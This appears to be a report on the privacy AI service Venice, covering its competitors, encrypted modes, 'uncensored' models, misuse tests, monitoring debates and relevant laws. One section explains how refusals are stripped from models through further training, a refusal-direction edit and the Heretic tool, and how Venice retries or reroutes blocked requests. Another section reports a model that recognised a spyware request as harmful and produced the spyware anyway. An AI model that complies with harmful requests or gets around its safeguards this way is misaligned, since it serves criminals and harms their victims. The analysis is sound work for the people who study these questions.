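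Bednar ranks AI services by how much a user has to take on trust. He puts providers that openly log prompts at the bottom, then services that hide users' identities or promise not to log, then enclaves, and the user's own hardware at the top. Venice sells services at the two middle levels and has competitors at both.

| Service | For | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | Consumers | Nothing about what model companies keep |
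| Proton's Lumo | Consumers | Nothing about what the server does with a prompt |
| Brave's Leo | Consumers | The enclave's code, for chats that run on NEAR AI |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Consumers | That the server runs software Apple has published |
| WhatsApp's message summaries | Consumers | The enclave's code, which Trail of Bits audited before launch |
| Tinfoil | Consumers and developers | The enclave's code |
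| Venice's E2EE mode | Consumers and developers | The first enclave's code |
| Cohere's Encrypted Vault | Businesses | The enclave's code, with a new certificate for every answer |
| Google Cloud's confidential GPUs | Businesses | The enclave's code, which the customer can write |
| A computer at home | Anyone who can afford it | Everything except the chips |

Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, works much like Venice's Anonymous mode. It passes prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic and others without the user's IP address. Lumo, which the Swiss email company Proton launched in July 2025, runs open-weight models on Proton's own servers and encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot read them. The servers must still process each prompt in readable form to answer it, but Proton promises not to log it. Both services have free versions, so Venice's privacy promises alone are unlikely to win it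 many customers.

Apple has the strongest position among consumer services because its customers don't have to do anything. When an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it first checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for researchers to inspect. Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Apple has since expanded it to Google Cloud, where it also relies on Intel's TDX and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. So Apple's users now depend on some of the same hardware as Venice's.

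Tinfoil is a much smaller rival, with a team of five at the time of *Tinfoil*, its own profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed it. Its founders include two MIT graduates with doctorates in secure hardware and cryptography. It offers a chatbot and an API for open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM, and its software checks the enclave before sending any data. If five people can build this, the technology alone will not keep competitors away from Venice, which had about 45 employees in July. Venice's customer base, familiar app and larger choice of models are harder to match.

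Business services handle failed checks more strictly than Phala's gateway did in Bednar's audit. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gives customers a program that runs on their own systems, verifies the enclave and encrypts every request. The program refuses to connect if the check fails, according to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*. The service runs Cohere's own models and some open-weight ones, and was available only in the United States, with Canada and the European Union to follow.

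Google rents out the parts for building such a service. Lugani and Narjala, who work on it at Google, describe free software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it in an enclave. Customers of a related product can ask Intel to verify the enclave instead of relying on Google's word. A hospital could run an open-weight model this way and know exactly what the enclave's code does, because its own staff or contractors would have written it. But it would need people who can do that work, while a Venice subscriber needs only a browser.

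Some people assemble their own protection. In October 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described an experimental "paranoid mode" for AI agents (Faridi, 2026, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*). It combines anonymous payments, the Tor network (which hides a user's IP address), and software that rewrites prompts before they leave the user's device. The design is meant to hide the account and IP address that Venice's proxy can see, and it could remove the woman's name from her letter before any company saw it.

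### The cost of a model at home

Running a model at home removes the need to trust a host, but Bednar calculates that it costs much more. Two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers together cost about $10,000 and can run a model with more than 200 billion parameters. He expects them to feel outdated after two years, which works out to $417 a month. Electricity adds $40 to $60, bringing the monthly total to about $460 to $480, roughly 26 times the price of Venice's Pro plan.

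The estimate assumes the computers are worth nothing after two years. An owner who kept them for four years would pay about $250 to $270 a month, still around 14 times the price of Pro.

Heavy use doesn't easily make up the difference, because open-weight models are cheap to rent. At Venice's December prices, $470 buys about 520,000 short requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or more than 17,000 a day for 30 days. A business might need that many, though a household wouldn't, but Bednar points out that these machines slow down when many requests arrive at once. They can also run only one large model at a time, while a Venice customer can switch between dozens.

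The main reason to buy a $10,000 machine to run AI locally is privacy. At $470 a month, it may be a reasonable business expense for a lawyer whose clients forbid any outside processing, but it clearly isn't for someone with one letter to write. Venice is targeting the large group of people who want more privacy than a free chatbot offers but won't spend $10,000 to get it.

### Private inference from OpenAI and Anthropic

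The largest AI companies may soon compete for the same users. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the subject. Anthropic's paper proposes trusted virtual machines in which customers' data stays encrypted until it reaches approved code. Anthropic would also use this kind of protection to keep thieves from copying its models. Miller writes that the labs' work builds on the chip makers' confidential computing, so it could share the hardware weaknesses of Venice's encrypted modes.

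If OpenAI offers private inference widely, Venice will lose part of its advantage. Venice sells GPT only in Anonymous mode, but OpenAI could run the same model in an enclave that its own staff cannot see into.

OpenAI could also include it at no extra cost. WhatsApp did this in 2016, when it finished turning on end-to-end encryption for more than a billion people. They got private messaging without paying for it or changing apps, which left other companies little room to charge for it. Venice could respond by lowering its prices, since Forster and Koh estimate that it keeps about half of its subscription revenue after direct costs, but it cannot undercut a free feature for long.

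OpenAI may not go that far. Memory, web search and agents that act on a user's behalf all need data to leave the enclave or be stored between chats, and Venice had to switch off several such features in E2EE mode. OpenAI would also find it harder to detect misuse. It could limit private inference to businesses, which would pay for it and might give up some features. Customers could check the enclave properly only if OpenAI published the software running inside it.

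A launch could help Venice. To sell a private mode, OpenAI would have to explain that its ordinary mode is less private, and its advertising would reach far more people than Venice's can. The launch would also confirm that demand for private inference is strong enough for a large company to spend money on it. Venice might be able to resell the service by relaying encrypted prompts to OpenAI, as it already does with NEAR AI and Phala. OpenAI would then see neither the text nor the customer's name, whereas people with OpenAI accounts would still reveal who they are and when they use the service.

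Venice is most at risk of losing customers who came for private access to GPT or Claude, because the makers of those models can offer stronger privacy protection. Customers who use open-weight models with fewer restrictions have less reason to leave, since OpenAI's models would still be trained to refuse some requests even if they ran in an enclave.

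## Uncensored models and misuse

Venice's "uncensored" models are open-weight models altered to rarely refuse requests. The best known is Venice Uncensored, which the open-source project Dolphin built with Venice from a model by the French company Mistral. OpenRouter lists it as a July 2025 release without the "default safety and alignment layers" of mainstream assistants. Dolphin wanted a later version to be "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", according to its page *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, and Venice made that version the default for all its users.

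Many of the models Venice offers still have restrictions set by their makers. Open-weight models such as Kimi keep the refusals they were trained to give, though Venice adds few filters of its own. Closed models keep their makers' filters. Venice's API has labelled the uncensored models since August 2026, according to *Venice.ai Change Log* (2026).

### How a model loses its refusals

A company can leave out a filter or rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model's parameters.

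One way to make an uncensored model is to train an existing one further. Dolphin trained Mistral's model on more text in two stages, then briefly on example answers. The resulting model's rules come mostly from the system prompt, and Dolphin suggests a prompt that tells the model to disregard ethics and the law.

The other method edits the parameters directly. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal numbers. If a model's internal state were only the two numbers (3, 4) and the refusal direction were (0, 1), removing that direction would leave (3, 0). Real models use thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. The edit leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. Venice has offered a model called GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic, and Heretic is also the name of a free program that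 automates such edits.

Neither method works on a closed model. When customers complain about blocked videos, Venice blames the models' makers and says it can't control their restrictions (Jack, in *Why are my videos being blocked?*). But it helps customers get around blocks. Since the summer of 2026, the app has suggested another model when moderation stops a request, and it automatically retries an image request if filters block every version. These features are equally useful whether or not the blocked request was innocent.

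### Venice's own safeguards

Venice's change logs and customers' posts show what several of its safeguards do.

| Safeguard | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Venice mode | Hides adult characters and screens adult images. Pro users can lock it with a PIN | Pro users can turn it off |
| Check on adult image models | Blocks prompts that may include children | Also blocks some prompts about adults |
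| Consent and likeness checks | Cover some videos based on pictures of people | Venice also offers a video model with face detection off |
| Review before publication | Covers characters and agents that users want to make public | Does not cover private chats |
| Content reports | Let users report what they see | Somebody has to see the content first |
| Rate limits | Cap paid API customers at 10,000 text requests a day | Still allows one request every nine seconds |

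*Venice.ai Change Log* (2025) dates the PIN to February 2025. In *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a customer pointed out that the mode covered only images and asked Venice to extend it to text. A parent who turned it on would therefore not have hidden explicit stories.

A customer complaint revealed the check on adult image models. In *Venice incorrectly flagging image prompts as inappropriate when using Z-Image Turbo only*, the customer wrote that Venice had blocked prompts that explicitly described an adult, while other models accepted the same prompts. A filter that stops sexual images of children is well worth having even if it wrongly blocks some pictures of adults.

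The model without face detection is a version of Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Venice added it to its API in August 2026. Venice's one-line announcement did not specify who can use it or whether they must first show that the person pictured has consented.

According to AirDroid, which sells parental controls, a child who uses incognito mode or clears the browser's data leaves no conversations for parents to check.

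### What other companies catch by reading prompts

Google looks for misuse with "a combination of automated systems and human review", according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic also monitors its services and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house for such reports (Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*).

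In August 2026, Nashville police arrested two men after tips from NCMEC, one over an AI-generated image and the other over material in several accounts, including one with the company behind the chatbot Grok. NCMEC received 4,700 tips involving AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to NewsChannel 5's *Recent Nashville arrests highlight AI's role in online child sexual exploitation*. These counts include any tip linked to AI, so they don't show how many people used AI to make abuse images.

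In a federal case in Pennsylvania, NCMEC flagged a Grok account, and investigators then found the same account and computer-generated images of minors on the suspect's phone, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026). Had he used a service like Venice, the images might still have been on his phone, but investigators might never have had a reason to search it.

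Reading prompts also lets a company connect requests that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware. OpenAI also found people who split their work among several companies' models, so even a company that keeps every prompt may see only part of a scheme.

### Which checks each mode allows

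The table shows what is technically possible. Venice does not necessarily run these checks.

| Check | Anonymous | Private | TEE | E2EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Usually | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Filter on Venice's servers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Filter run by the host | Yes, for most closed models | Possible | Only inside the enclave | Only inside the enclave |
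| Later review of conversations | By the model's maker, if it keeps them | No | No | No |

In Anonymous mode, Anthropic can recognise a dangerous prompt but knows only that it came from Venice. It can refuse the request or complain to Venice, but it cannot ban the person. OpenAI lets developers attach a code to each end user's requests so that it can block one user without knowing their name. If Venice sent such codes, OpenAI could also link all of that user's prompts, which would make the user easier to identify.

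In E2EE mode, a filter could run only in Venice's app or inside the enclave. API customers write their own software, so they could leave out the app's filter. A filter inside the enclave would be harder to avoid, and it could refuse a request or show a suicidal user a helpline number without revealing anything to Venice. But it would check each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who spread a project over ten accounts.

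By the end of August 2026, Venice had withdrawn two uncensored models that ran in enclaves. Such models are the hardest to police because they refuse few requests and the host cannot read the prompts. Venice retired several ordinary enclave models in the same period, so the withdrawals may have been routine.

In every mode, Venice can use its metadata to limit each account's request rate and close suspicious accounts. Card companies provide another check, because they often refuse to serve sites they consider risky. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor over adult content. This check on Venice has weakened now that customers can pay for monthly plans in crypto. Venice could survive losing its card processor more easily than most companies, although most of its users do not pay in crypto.

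### Tests and reports of misuse

Certo, a phone-security company, ran the most detailed outside test of Venice. Its researchers asked for a phishing email and several kinds of malicious software, including ransomware and phone spyware, and Venice produced all of them, though it added a warning to the ransomware (Taylor, in *Unleashed AI*). Certo also found people recommending Venice on hacking forums. Certo's article is undated, but KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime* (2025) reported the findings on 3 June 2025.

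In the spyware test, the model's visible reasoning showed that it identified the request as harmful but complied because of its instructions. Venice's system prompt therefore contributed to the result, and the same model might have refused on another platform.

Certo tried only a handful of requests, and it sells protection against the kind of spyware it asked for. Taylor calls the code functional but does not describe running it against a realistic target. Forum posts that praise a tool are not evidence of crimes committed with it. Venice has since replaced most of its models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the current ones.

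Mainstream chatbots fail such tests too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten of them with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and eight would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The tests did not include Venice. The big companies' chatbots don't reliably refuse, but a would-be attacker who uses them risks being banned or reported to the police.

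### How much harm does Venice add?

Anyone can download Venice Uncensored and run it without Venice. Its 24 billion parameters take up about 48 GB at the usual two bytes each, but a version compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 12 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Removing the safeguards from other models is nearly as easy. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers from the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

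A determined criminal with some technical skill therefore gains little from Venice. Venice makes more difference to people who lack a suitable computer or the patience to set up a model, and there are many more of them. It gives them an app, a free plan and much larger models than a home computer can run.

Venice also helped to create the model, which weakens the defence that people can get it elsewhere. However, Dolphin had released similar models before the partnership, so something close to Venice Uncensored would probably exist anyway.

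Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, links a major surge in sexual images of children to AI models that are partly or fully open-source. People could still run those models on their own computers if Venice closed.

### Two views of monitoring

Voorhees and Proudman want Venice to treat its users as adults, and chatbots do refuse many people who have good reasons to ask. A nurse needs to know which doses are lethal, and a novelist may need to write a convincing murderer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that users of mainstream chatbots complain that innocuous requests are refused, while some harmful requests still get through.

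Their case against central records is stronger, because monitoring affects everyone. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations involve a serious crime, and a filter catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging one innocent conversation in 1,000. Reviewers would have to read about 10,100 private conversations to find those 99. Mistakes can also harm the people flagged. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had flagged a father over photos of his son taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

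Child-protection groups and the police can answer that some victims cannot be found any other way. A child in an abusive image cannot report it and may not know it exists. Thorn, a US child-protection organisation, recommends that AI companies test whether their models produce such material, design them to resist producing it, and report what they find. A company that cannot see prompts can do the first two, but it has much less to report.

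Safety researchers lose information as well. If a new kind of fraud appears on ChatGPT, OpenAI can study the conversations, improve its filters and warn others. Venice might learn about the same fraud only from its victims.

Records help only if the company acts on them. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police at the time. Critics of monitoring can point out that it failed to prevent the attack. Supporters can reply that OpenAI at least had a warning it could have passed on, and that Venice would have had none.

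Venice could reduce the harm without keeping conversations by running a narrow filter for sexual images of children in every mode, including inside the enclaves. It could publish the code so that customers could see that the filter detects nothing else. Venice already blocks some prompts of this kind, so it should have no objection in principle. The filter would not address fraud or malware, where harmful and legitimate requests look much more alike.

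### Laws that may apply

Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual deepfakes, children and self-harm. How far these laws reach Venice depends on definitions that courts have barely tested.

| Place | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Take It Down Act (2025) | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
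| New York | AI companion law (in force November 2025) | Requires a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the user is talking to a machine |
| California | SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Sets similar duties for companion chatbots, with extra protection for users known to be minors |
| European Union | AI Act amendment (agreed May 2026) | Bans AI systems for making sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The agreed deadline was 2 December 2026 |
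| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act (age checks since 2025) | Requires effective age checks on services that provide pornography, including AI-generated pornography |
| United Kingdom | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Makes it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent |
| United Kingdom | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Makes it a crime to make or supply AI tools designed to produce child abuse images |

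US federal law also requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to look for it. Venice can therefore comply while seeing almost none of its users' content. However, a report made through its button for reporting content may give Venice knowledge it then has to act on.

The Take It Down Act mostly concerns publication, so it has little effect on an image that stays on a user's device. Its removal duty covers platforms that mainly host users' content. Venice's private chats do not fit that description, although the company also lets users publish some of their work. The New York and California laws are more likely to matter if Venice's role-play characters count as companions. In E2EE mode, Venice's servers cannot check chats for signs of suicidal thoughts, so detection would have to happen in the app, the model or the enclave.

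Britain's age-check rule may be the easiest to enforce. If Venice serves adult images to British users without checking their ages, the regulator, Ofcom, could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company of Venice's size, the limit would be £18 million, more than a third of what it raised in July. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of a much smaller service, a "nudify" site, £50,000 for lacking age checks.

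As of early December 2026, no regulator, prosecutor or private plaintiff appears to have taken public action against Venice over its models' output. The closest precedent may be the legal action over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over the images on 23 November, under consumer-protection laws. Virginia's attorney general said the companies had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The companies say they acted promptly to tighten protections.

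Both states argue that the companies misled customers about Grok's safeguards. That argument would be harder to make against Venice, which advertises how few restrictions it has. But Oregon also claims that the companies broke trade practices law simply by releasing Grok without enough protection (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court accepts that claim, Venice's openness about its lack of filters would be no defence, and its advertising could be used as evidence against it.
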